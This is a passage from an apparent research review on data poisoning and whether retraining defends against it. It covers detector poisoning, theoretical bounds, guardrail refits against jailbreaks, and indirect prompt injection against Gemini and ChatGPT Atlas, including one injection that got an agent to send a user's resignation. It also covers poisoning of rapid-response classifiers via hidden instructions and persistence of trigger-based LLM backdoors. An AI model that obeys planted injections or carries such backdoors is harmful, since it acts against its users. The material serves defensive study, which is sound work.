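Some evidence suggested that neural networks would be harder to poison gradually. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested detectors built on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress normal data and reconstruct it. The detector raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs a set of sensor readings badly. The data came from a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and falsified one sensor's readings, for example to report a low water level so that a tank would overflow. The operator retrained the detector regularly, but only on data that had caused no alarm.

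Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. They hid much weaker versions of four, one of which was too small to cause an alarm even without poisoning. Having the detector monitor two more related sensors stopped the poisoning for the other three. They concluded that physical processes are hard to fake because the laws of physics tie the readings of different sensors together.

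Two years later, Kravchik and Shabtai largely overturned this result with two new co-authors. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) used seven of the same ten attacks. In its simpler method, the attacker starts from normal readings and moves halfway towards the readings they eventually want to send. If this would cause an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the detector retrains on the false readings, and the attacker takes the next step from there.

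This method hid six of the seven attacks within 1 to 39 rounds of poison, whether the detector looked at short or long stretches of data. At the default alarm threshold, it also hid the seventh in one or two rounds. When Kravchik and colleagues halved the threshold, it hid that attack only if the detector looked at very short stretches. For two of the attacks, the detector monitored the same four signals as in the 2020 study, where monitoring them had stopped the poisoning. The two studies scaled the data and simulated the attacks differently, so it is hard to tell what caused the reversal.

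Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, a harder target because its controllers react to false readings and change the other sensors' values. They hid all four attacks, each of which forced the plant to shut down.

| Attack on the simulated plant | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poison samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
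| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts in the second attack came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The attacker in these tests knew the detector's design and when the operator would retrain it. With less knowledge, the attack was much less reliable. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed in every test against a different type of neural network. A stricter alarm threshold also helped, as did running two detectors that look at different lengths of data. In one test, the attacker needed 3 or 5 poison samples to fool one detector and 12 to fool both. These measures make slow poisoning harder, but the original claim that autoencoders resist it no longer holds.

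### How much harm the same contamination does

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues compared eleven detectors on data from the same water plant. They added recorded attack data to the normal training data in one step, as might happen if an operator refits a detector on badly checked logs, and did not simulate slow poisoning. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed attacks and false alarms.

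The same contamination affected the detectors very differently. Adding randomly chosen attack data equal to 1% of the normal training data reduced the F1 score of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.85 to about 0.34. An autoencoder that analyses sequences had the best score on clean data, 0.88, and fell to about 0.44. A simpler autoencoder declined gradually, to about 0.57 with 10% contamination. PCA never lost more than 0.045, and a detector based on random trees lost nothing, although it had been one of the least accurate on clean data. An operator who chose a detector by its accuracy on clean data could easily have picked one that a little contamination would make much less accurate.

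PCA's good result is consistent with the findings of Rubinstein and colleagues, whose attacker designed the junk traffic to mislead PCA. Ozbek and colleagues chose existing attack data at random or by how close it was to the average normal reading, and they say that a more carefully designed attack could do more damage. They also reset each detector's alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled data after every contaminated training run. An operator whose validation data comes from the same contaminated logs as the training data would not have that protection.

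## The case that retraining works only within limits

Lowd and Meek tested one kind of attack on a retrained filter, and Nelson and colleagues tested others, but neither set of experiments can show how a retrained model would do against the worst possible attack. Researchers who take the intermediate position try to calculate this. They set limits on the attacker, such as how much of the training data the attacker controls, and then work out the most damage any attack within those limits could cause.

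### How far an attacker can drag a running mean

Some of the clearest results come from Kloft and Laskov (2010), who studied a very simple anomaly detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector treats each piece of data as a point in space. It accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance, called the radius, of the mean of the points already accepted, and raises an alarm otherwise. It retrains after every accepted point by updating the mean.

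The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point that lies outside the radius. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector but can only add data, not change or delete it. The attacker's best move is to send a point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious point. The detector accepts it, and the mean moves slightly in that direction. The attacker repeats this from each new position, much as in the slow attack on network detectors. Once the mean has moved by two radii, the detector accepts a malicious point that was originally two radii outside the boundary.

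Suppose the detector starts with *n* points and never forgets any. The first attack point is one of *n* + 1 points, so it moves the mean by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius. The next moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points, the total is

shift ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii

Now suppose the detector has a fixed training window of *n* points, so that each new point replaces an old one. Every attack point then moves the mean by 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it, and

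shift = *i*/*n* radii

The table shows how many attack points are needed when *n* is 1,000.

| Shift wanted | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Training a detector on all past data makes it extremely hard for an attacker to shift it far, but also stops it from adapting to real changes. Training only on a window of recent data lets the detector adapt, but makes the attack much easier.

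Choosing carefully which old point to drop doesn't help. The formula for the fixed window holds exactly if the detector removes the current mean, weighted as one point, and on average if it drops a random point. Dropping the old point most similar to the new one keeps the data varied, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points. In data with many dimensions, it grew even faster than under the simpler rule.

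### Why the attacker's share limits the shift

In these calculations, the attacker supplies all the new data. In practice, ordinary data keeps arriving too and pulls the mean back towards its original position. Let *v* be the attacker's share of the new points and *D* the current shift in radii. With a fixed window, each new point has one of two effects:

- With probability *v* it comes from the attacker and moves the mean outwards by 1/*n*.
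- With probability 1 − *v* it is an ordinary point. Ordinary points lie, on average, at the original mean, so it moves the mean back by an average of *D*/*n*.

The expected change per point is therefore

[*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*] / *n*

At the start *D* is zero and nothing opposes the attacker. As *D* grows, so does the pull of the ordinary points, until the two effects cancel out. This happens when *v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, or

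*D* = *v*/(1 − *v*)

The expected shift approaches a limit that depends on the attacker's share of the new data, but never exceeds it, however long the attack continues. An attacker with 5% of the new data can expect to shift the mean by at most 0.05 radii. The limit is 0.43 radii with 30% and one radius with 50%.

In this model, how far the mean can drift depends on the attacker's share, not on the window length *n*. The window length affects only the speed of the attack, because each new point closes a fraction (1 − *v*)/*n* of the remaining gap. At a 5% share, the mean gets halfway to its limit after about 730 new points if the window holds 1,000, and after about 7,300 if it holds 10,000.

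The result assumes that the attacker's share stays constant, that attack points arrive at random among the ordinary ones, and that the ordinary data never changes. The last assumption is odd, because the detector has a window to handle changes in ordinary data, and an attacker could try to pass off a shift as a natural trend. The limit also applies only to the expected shift. Kloft and Laskov showed that the actual shift stays close to the expected one when the window is large and the attack is long, but can go further by chance when the window is small. Finally, a mean gives every point the same weight, which a more complex model need not do. In some experiments on language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

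### Switching off retraining when false alarms rise

Kloft and Laskov also dropped the assumption that the detector accepts every ordinary point. As the mean moves, some ordinary points on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector raises false alarms for them and doesn't train on them, so they no longer pull the mean back. The attacker's share of the accepted data rises, and the mean can move faster.

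To prevent this, the operator monitors the false positive rate. If it exceeds a chosen limit *α*, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and temporarily stops retraining. With this rule, the expected shift is at most

[*v* + *α*(1 − *v*)] / [(1 − *v*)(1 − *α*)]

If *α* is zero, this limit is the same as the earlier one. For an attacker with a 5% share, allowing 0.5% false positives raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, and allowing 2.5% raises it to 0.080. The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false positive rate before training on new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for that estimate. The operator then has to retrain less often than they could without this safeguard.

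They tested their results on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at the Fraunhofer FIRST research institute and 20 types of attack from Metasploit, a security testing tool. Poisoning was easy when the attacker supplied all the new data. Against a detector trained on 250 requests, each of the 20 attacks needed at most about 88 poisoned requests.

They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need to hide each attack. The shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and five of the 20 were below 10%. They were this low because the attacks looked much like normal traffic. Even the most unusual attack was only 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so a limit of 0.43 radii, for an attacker with 30% of the data, would not have stopped any of them.

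Kloft and Laskov also report a simulation of the poisoning for only one of the 20 attacks, on a Microsoft web server. The formula predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%, which closely matches the prediction, although they drew the ordinary traffic from a fixed collection.

The protection this gives depends on how much traffic the site gets. To make up 15% of the traffic, an attacker would have to send about 176,000 requests a day to a site that gets a million ordinary ones, but only about 176 to a site that gets a thousand.

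### A limit on accuracy that more data can't change

The centroid detector is unusually simple, and a better learning method might resist poisoning completely. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no method can do so in general. In their model, each training example is honest with probability 1 − *v*. Otherwise, an attacker who knows everything about the learner chooses both the example and its label. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can guarantee an error rate below *ε* only if

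*v* < *ε*/(1 + *ε*)

An attacker with a share *v* of the data can force an error rate of at least *v*/(1 − *v*), which is the ratio of attack examples to honest ones. This is the same expression as for the running mean.

The proof describes two situations that the learner can't tell apart. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a short version, illustrated here with spam. Suppose a newsletter makes up 10% of all mail, and the filter has to learn whether users consider it spam. The training set has 10,000 honest messages, including about 1,000 copies of the newsletter, all labelled ham. An attacker adds another 1,000 copies labelled spam, so the filter sees about 1,000 copies with each label.

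If a newsletter makes up 10% of mail and users want it, an attacker can add an equal number of copies labelled spam to the training set. If users consider the newsletter spam, the attacker can label the copies ham instead, and the training set will be the same. Whichever way the filter classifies the newsletter, it will be wrong in one of these cases and misclassify 10% of all mail. The attacker needs to supply only one in eleven training messages, or 9.1%.

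Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help. With 11 million messages, the training data would contain a million copies with each label, and the filter would still have no basis for choosing between them. More data reduces random errors because they tend to average out, but the attacker's errors all push in the same direction, so they grow in proportion to the honest data. Retraining more often on the same mixture doesn't change the limit either.

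Random mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li cite Angluin and Laird, who showed that for some kinds of problem a learner can cope with random label errors at any rate below one half. Sculley and Cormack's results for spam filters fit this pattern.

The limit describes the best possible learner in the worst possible case, so actual results can be better or worse. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can force an error rate of about 1% on any learner. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack did far more damage with the same share of messages, so most of that damage was due to SpamBayes rather than the limit. But the worst case requires a common type of input, like the newsletter, that the rest of the data gives no information about.

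*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a learner can halve the limit by giving some of its answers at random. If the filter classifies each copy of the newsletter by coin toss, it gets half of them wrong in either situation, so it misclassifies 5% of all mail instead of 10%. Researchers already knew that no learner could get below half the original limit, but Blanc's method is the first to reach it with a reasonable amount of data. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states Kearns and Li's result with a threshold that corresponds to this halved limit.

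Blanc also covers a stronger attacker, who sees the whole honest dataset before choosing which examples to replace. The table shows the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee when the attacker controls 5% of the data.

| Attacker | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds examples without choosing which honest ones to replace | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Chooses which honest examples to replace | 10% | 7.5% |

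### Knowing which source each example came from

In the newsletter example, the filter has only the content and label of each message. It can often do better if it also has the source. Suppose the 11,000 messages come from eleven mail providers, each of which supplies 1,000. Ten providers are honest, and each has about 100 copies of the newsletter, labelled ham. The eleventh has 1,000 copies labelled spam. In the merged data the labels are tied, but a comparison of the providers shows ten that agree and one that is completely different.

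Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the framework that Kearns and Li also used, in which a learner must reach a chosen accuracy with high probability. The method finds the model whose error rates on two sources differ most, and uses that difference as the distance between the sources. If the distance is small, every model does about equally well on both sources, so it makes little difference which one the learner trains on. The learner trusts a source if it is close to at least half of the others, and trains on all the trusted sources together.

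The method works as long as fewer than half of the sources are hostile. Any source that is close to at least half of the others must then be close to at least one honest source, which limits the harm it can do. A hostile provider could avoid detection by sending an ordinary mix of mail with only its 100 copies of the newsletter mislabelled, but the filter would still learn the right answer because 1,000 correct labels would outweigh the 100 wrong ones.

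Unlike in Kearns and Li's model, the error caused by the attacker can shrink to zero. If a share *h* of the sources is hostile and each source supplies *m* examples, the attack adds an error of roughly *h*/√*m*, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the learner needs more data from each source. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that adding more sources while keeping *m* fixed may not help, and that a learner that merges all the data first loses the guarantee, even if it then uses a robust training method.

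Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, found a similar pattern in a simpler problem. Their example is a phone keyboard that learns which word people mean when they mistype it. Each user supplies *k* examples, and a small share *h* of the users is hostile. The best achievable error is about *h*/√*k*, however many users there are. Going from 100 examples per user to 10,000 cuts this error by a factor of ten. One of their algorithms takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible words, and the other is practical only when each user supplies few examples. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) addresses the problem of finding faster algorithms.

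These guarantees require most sources to be honest and to provide similar data, and neither is certain in practice. Someone who can cheaply create email accounts or websites can control most of the sources without producing much of the data. Honest sources also differ, so a method that compares them may reject an honest but unusual one.

### Checking a small part of the data

An operator who can't rely on an honest majority can instead compare each source with a small set of trusted examples. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, used such a set to give each source a weight. Sources that resemble the trusted examples get more weight, but the method also spreads the weight widely to use as much data as possible. A setting controls the balance between these aims, ranging from treating all data equally to using only the source most similar to the trusted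 set.

In their experiments, this did better than training on either all the data or the trusted set alone, for every kind and amount of contamination they tried. They made no assumption about how many sources were corrupted. However, their attacker was weaker than the one in the 2020 paper, because it could corrupt the distribution a source's examples came from but could not choose individual examples.

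*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers an even harder case, in which most of the data may be hostile and the learner doesn't know the sources. If half of the data is fake, the attacker can give it the same shape as the real data but a different centre, and the learner can't tell from the data which half is real. The learner can still narrow the answer down to two candidates. More generally, Charikar and colleagues showed that a learner can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to correct. Fake data that resembles the real data can bias the result only slightly, while fake data that differs a lot forms a separate group and adds a candidate to the list.

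A few verified examples are then enough to choose from the list. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 100 roughly doubles it. The newsletter example has two candidates. An operator who carefully checked 30 random messages would expect to find about three copies of the newsletter, which would be enough to choose between the two candidates.

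This is encouraging for retraining, since an operator may be able to check 30 messages before each refit but not 11,000. The verified messages have to be recent, though, because the method assumes that they come from the same distribution as the honest part of the new data. Charikar and colleagues also proved their results for convex problems, such as estimating a mean, where any local optimum is the best solution overall, and training a neural network is not convex. Even for means, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier methods produced lists in which even the best answer had a large error.

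### A vote among models from different months

All the guarantees so far limit the attacker's share of the data or of the sources. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that an operator often can't know this share, because anyone can post more text online or pose as many users. They limit the time available to the attacker instead, using the date on which each example became available. They define two measures of an attack:

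- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Temporal aggregation is a defence suited to an operator who retrains at regular intervals. In each period, the operator trains one new model on recent data only, such as the past month's, and keeps the older models. The latest *k* models decide each case by majority vote. Poison can change a model's vote only if that model's training data includes a poisoned period. This limit holds however many examples the attacker adds in that period.

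Suppose seven models, each trained on a different month of data from January to July, classify a news headline. The February model votes for "world news" and the other six for "politics". If an attack began in June, it can have affected only the June and July models. In the worst case both would switch to "world news", and "politics" would still win four votes to three. If the attack began in May, three models could switch, and "politics" would lose four to three. The result is therefore safe against any attack with an earliness of up to two months.

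The same count shows that the result is safe against any attack lasting up to two months, whenever it took place. But if each model were trained on three months of data, poison from a single month would reach three models, and three switched votes are enough to reverse the result.

The proof assumes that attackers can delay an example, for instance by blocking someone's upload and posting it later, but can't give it a date before the attack began. This assumption is reasonable if the operator records when each example first arrived. It is less safe for web pages that carry their own dates, since an attacker who takes over an old page might change the text and keep the old date.

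Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published over 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 news categories. They tested on each month from the 37th onwards, using only models trained on earlier months. They counted the votes for each headline, as in the example above, to find how long an attack would have to last to change the result, without carrying out an attack.

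A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, and a vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For what Wang and Feizi call a sizable share of the headlines, the vote was provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The vote required little extra computation because the operator still trains only one new model a month.

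Old models are more useful for some topics than for others. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest twelve months of data instead of the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%. A defence that uses old data is therefore likely to lose the most accuracy where the news changes fastest.

All the monthly models also shared a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, which turned each headline into numbers. Each month, Wang and Feizi trained only a simple classifier on top of it. The proof covers poison in the monthly headlines, but if RoBERTa itself contained a backdoor, every model in the vote could have it.

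More frequent retraining doesn't strengthen this defence. An attacker who can change more than half of the votes can always decide the result, so a vote among 24 models can't protect against attacks that began more than 12 periods ago. That limit is a year with monthly retraining, but only 12 weeks with weekly retraining. To get a year's protection from weekly models, the operator would need about 104 of them, each trained on roughly a quarter as much data as a monthly one.

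## Whether the defender can retrain faster than the attacker adapts

Lowd and Meek wrote that the effectiveness of retraining against good word attacks depends on "the relative responsiveness of the attacker and the filter". They assumed that the filter would be faster, but did not measure the speed of either.

### A week in the race

An attacker searches for a trick that gets past the current model, then uses it. Once users or staff notice, the operator collects labelled examples, trains on them at the next refit, then tests and releases the new model. The trick stops working, and the attacker starts searching again.

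Suppose a spammer needs three days to find a word list that gets spam past a new filter. Reporting and labelling that spam takes one day, and training, testing and releasing another filter takes one more. The operator starts a refit every Monday morning, so each new filter goes live on Tuesday. The spammer has a working list by Friday, and the operator has labelled examples by Saturday but doesn't start the next refit until Monday. The list stops working on Tuesday, after four days of use in a seven-day cycle.

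With daily refits, the operator would start training on Saturday and release the filter on Sunday. The list would then work for two days in each five-day cycle. Retraining seven times as often reduces exposure only from 57% to 40% of the time. Refitting more than once a day wouldn't help, because labelling and release still take two days.

The table shows how exposure changes if one of the other times changes.

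| Case | Weekly refits | Daily refits |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 of 7 days (57%) | 2 of 5 days (40%) |
| Spammer searches for only half a day | 6.5 of 7 days (93%) | 2.5 of 3 days (83%) |
| Reporting and labelling take five days | 11 of 14 days (79%) | 6 of 9 days (67%) |

The filter is safe only while the spammer is searching for good words. A spammer with several unused lists of them doesn't need to search and could switch lists after every refit. Searching can also be quick. Lowd and Meek's simpler attack found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages in over 60% of trials, and they noted that a spammer can test many words at once.

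*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game between a defender and an attacker in which the long-run outcome depends on whether the number of possible attacks is finite. If it is finite, the defender can eventually cover them all, under certain conditions. If it is infinite, the defender can eventually cover any particular attack, but others will always remain uncovered.

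### Refitting a classifier on a few jailbreaks

AI developers must likewise keep up with new jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful material its developer trained it to refuse. Many developers screen prompts with a separate, smaller classifier, often called a guardrail. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed updating this classifier whenever a new kind of jailbreak appears, because attackers had broken even strong fixed defences within hours of release.

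Researchers tested retraining as a defence against six kinds of jailbreak, starting from as little as one successful example of each. A language model wrote variations on the examples, with up to 1,000 attempts for each kind, and the researchers trained a classifier on these variations and on ordinary prompts. New jailbreaks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions that the classifier had not trained on, such as requests in a different code, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The system refused ordinary prompts only slightly more often.

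When the researchers only repeated the original examples, about 12% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the most variations. Lowd and Meek duplicated messages, which corresponds to the weaker method.

However, Peng and colleagues chose the modified jailbreaks in advance, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the updated classifier. They also warned that the approach suits only attacks where a single failure does little harm. Blocking later requests cannot prevent a disaster if one answer is enough to cause it.

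### How long a refit takes in practice

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to update a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours, and an automated check takes three more. Training takes six hours, for a total of 16, or 24 if the model needs a second round. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

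From April to June 2026, 15 new threats needed a refit, about five a month. The automated system handled 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Under the manual process, staff could handle only three or four threats a month, so they would have fallen behind.

These times don't include the period before staff learn of a threat. A refit also needs at least 30 examples, which may take a long time to collect if the attack is rarely used. In the same tests, a rival system that updates itself only when prompts look unusual never trained on two kinds of misinformation, because they read like ordinary text.

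Refitting the guardrail for one threat also did little to prepare it for the next. Before the first refit, its F1 score on prompts disguised with mathematical symbols was 0.58. After five refits for other threats, the score was only 0.69, and it reached 0.97 only when the sixth refit covered that disguise. An attacker who had found the disguise early could have saved it for use after the fifth refit.

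### Attackers who search again after the refit

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested an attacker who searches again after the defender has retrained, which Lowd and Meek did not do. They studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how they generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with correct responses and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs.

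At first this seemed to work well. A set of old injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5. For two of their three search methods, the table shows how often the best injection obtained a user's passport number, with the number of test queries in brackets.

| Task and type of injection | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
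|---|---|---|
| Email, natural language | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar, natural language | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Email, random-looking text | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar, random-looking text | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% |

Training almost eliminated the random-looking injections, but an attacker could switch to natural language. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, which may explain why the calendar attack remained so successful. That attack also took half as many queries as before, so retraining did not slow the attacker's search in this case. Shi and colleagues said that without the new searches they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was much more robust than it was.

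The attacked model lacked the additional safeguards that Google uses in its products. With a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, the success rate of the calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Retraining was more useful combined with another defence than alone.

Published defences by other groups did no better against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes new attacks on twelve of them, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One model trained to resist injections had let through only 2% of a standard set, but a search designed for that model raised the figure to 96%. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants defeated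 every defence in it.

Nobody updated these defences during the tests, so the results show only how well attackers adapt to a fixed defence. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how quickly. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) similarly reports that fixed guardrails that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. It uses this result to argue for defences that keep learning.

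Nasr and colleagues report that in earlier work on image classifiers, training on a fixed set of attacks failed quickly. Training gave meaningful protection only when it searched for new attacks against the model as the model learned, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Li and colleagues' RAD follows the same principle for spam filters.

### Finding attacks before attackers use them

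A defender can avoid the delay in noticing an attack by finding it before attackers do. OpenAI adopted this approach for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that users were sharing prompt injections that worked against Atlas soon after its launch in October 2025. OpenAI said at the time that it had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

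Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker, a language model that learns by trial and error to write injections. It tries each one on a simulated agent, sees the agent's reasoning and revises the injection. In one example, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to their boss. OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks that worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

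OpenAI's automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning. If it finds a trick first, OpenAI can release a fix before anyone uses the trick. But outsiders may find different tricks, and OpenAI gave no success rates or response times that would show who is ahead. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

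*DARWIN* (2026) also pairs an evolving attacker with a guardrail that trains on the attacks. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, but this figure doesn't measure how long a new attacker would need to get past it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes experience with classifiers in production, warns that developers who test only with synthetic attacks may overfit to them, and recommends regular attacks by human testers as well. The paper also reports that bugs in the software around a classifier can let jailbreaks through, and retraining would not fix those bugs.

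### Refits in hours and refits in months

A spam filter or small guardrail takes little enough compute to refit daily or weekly. Large language models take months to replace, and Google's improved resistance to injections came with a new model version. If the operator in the worked example refitted only every 182 days, the spammer's list would work for 179 of them.

A full refit can take months, but developers can respond within days by updating smaller parts of the system between major releases. Sangfor's guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters and can run alongside a much larger model, which doesn't have to change when the guardrail does. OpenAI released a newly trained version of its browser agent without waiting for a new generation of models. But updating a guardrail doesn't remove anything harmful the main model learned from its training data.

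### Why speed does little against poisoning

These results are about evasion, where each successful attack gives the operator an example to learn from. Poisoning starts to work at the refit, the same step that stops the spammer in the worked example. There may therefore be nothing to report or label in time, especially if the poison plants a backdoor.

Fast refitting can also give attackers a way to poison the training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked Peng and colleagues' method. They submitted real jailbreaks containing hidden instructions for the language model that writes the variations. The model then added text of the attacker's choice to the training set, where that text was labelled as harmful. Eighteen submissions were enough to poison 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

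In one test, the refitted classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. In another, it let through 96% of harmful prompts that contained a trigger. The submissions were real jailbreaks, so checking whether they were genuine would not have helped.

A separate model that screened submissions for hidden instructions missed about 10% of the poisoned ones. When Huang and colleagues instead wrote the variations with a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the share of law questions blocked fell to 0%. But Nasr and colleagues had defeated that same model 96% of the time with a search designed for it, so a more persistent poisoner might succeed too.

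Checking data more carefully before a refit takes time. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept human confirmation in their system, partly because it makes poisoning harder. In the worked example, an extra day of checks would not change exposure with weekly refits, because the labelled examples would still be ready by Monday, but it would raise exposure from 40% to 50% with daily refits. An operator who refits weekly may therefore be able to check the data more thoroughly without increasing exposure.

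### Measuring who is ahead

To find out which side is faster for a particular system, an operator has to time both. For the defender, this means recording when an attack first succeeded, when someone noticed it, when labelled examples were ready and when the fix went live. The first date is the hardest to establish, but the operator can estimate it by running the refitted classifier on stored traffic from before the refit. Staff should also label a random sample of accepted traffic, because otherwise the figures will omit attacks that nobody reported.

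To measure how fast an attacker can adapt, the operator can give testers the new version after each refit and record how long they take to find an attack that works reliably. The testers should include people as well as programs, and should have the same budget each time. The operator needs to repeat the test over several refits to see whether attacks are getting harder to find. Shi and colleagues come close to this by running their attacks on successive versions of Gemini, but they count queries instead of days.

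The operator can then compare the two sets of times. With daily refits and two days for labelling and release, as in the worked example, exposure stays at or below 10% only if the attacker's search takes at least 18 days. The operator should also track false positives, since a classifier that blocks too many ordinary prompts could seem to be ahead of the attacker.

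## Whether old poison survives a refit

An operator who keeps all new poison out of the training data may still have old poison in the archive or in the model. The next refit may remove it, depending on whether the operator discards the old weights, the old data or both.

### Cleaning a word-count filter

A word-count filter such as SpamBayes is easy to clean, because everything it has learned is in a table of counts. In the earlier example of a dictionary attack, 101 messages raised the score of "agenda" from 0.09 to 0.68. If the operator discards the table and counts again from the 10,000 clean messages, the score returns to exactly 0.09. Subtracting the 101 messages from the existing counts has the same effect.

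Both methods require the operator to know which messages to leave out. An operator who doesn't know and keeps adding clean mail to the old counts only dilutes the attack. After another 10,000 clean messages of the same kind, the score of "agenda" is still 0.52. After 90,000 more, it is 0.23, well above its original value.

### Why a neural network can keep old poison

Each weight in a neural network contributes to many behaviours, so the operator can't subtract one example's effect as they could from a table of counts. Clean data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so a model that continues training on clean data can forget the backdoor only as a side effect of learning other things.

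Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how fast this happens in Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and added poisoned text until a trigger phrase almost always made the model switch from English to German. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

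Attack success started near 100% in all three models and fell slowly, at a different rate in each. The models differed only in how the researchers had mixed the poison into the training data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues did not try to explain the differences.

In another run, researchers poisoned the model near the end of its pretraining and then finished training it on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 would lower it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise, and therefore harder to find by accident. At first the model sometimes switched language after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but soon it switched only after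 the trigger itself.

Enough clean training can nearly remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. After 100,000 clean examples, the trigger almost never worked.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour needed far fewer examples. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor and then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced attack success to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. An operator can do this without knowing the trigger, but needs to know what the backdoor makes the model do.

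### Pretraining poison after clean post-training

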